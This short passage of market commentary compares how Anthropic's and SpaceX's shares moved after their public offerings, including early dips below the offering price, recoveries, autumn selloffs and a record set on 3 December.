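Like SpaceX's shares, Anthropic's jumped and then fell below the offering price in about a week, but they were back above it within days. SpaceX also recovered, and by mid-October it was worth 15% more than at its offering, before the autumn selloffs reduced its value again. SpaceX's shares had been trading for about four months when those losses came, while Anthropic's had been trading for two weeks when they set their record on 3 December.
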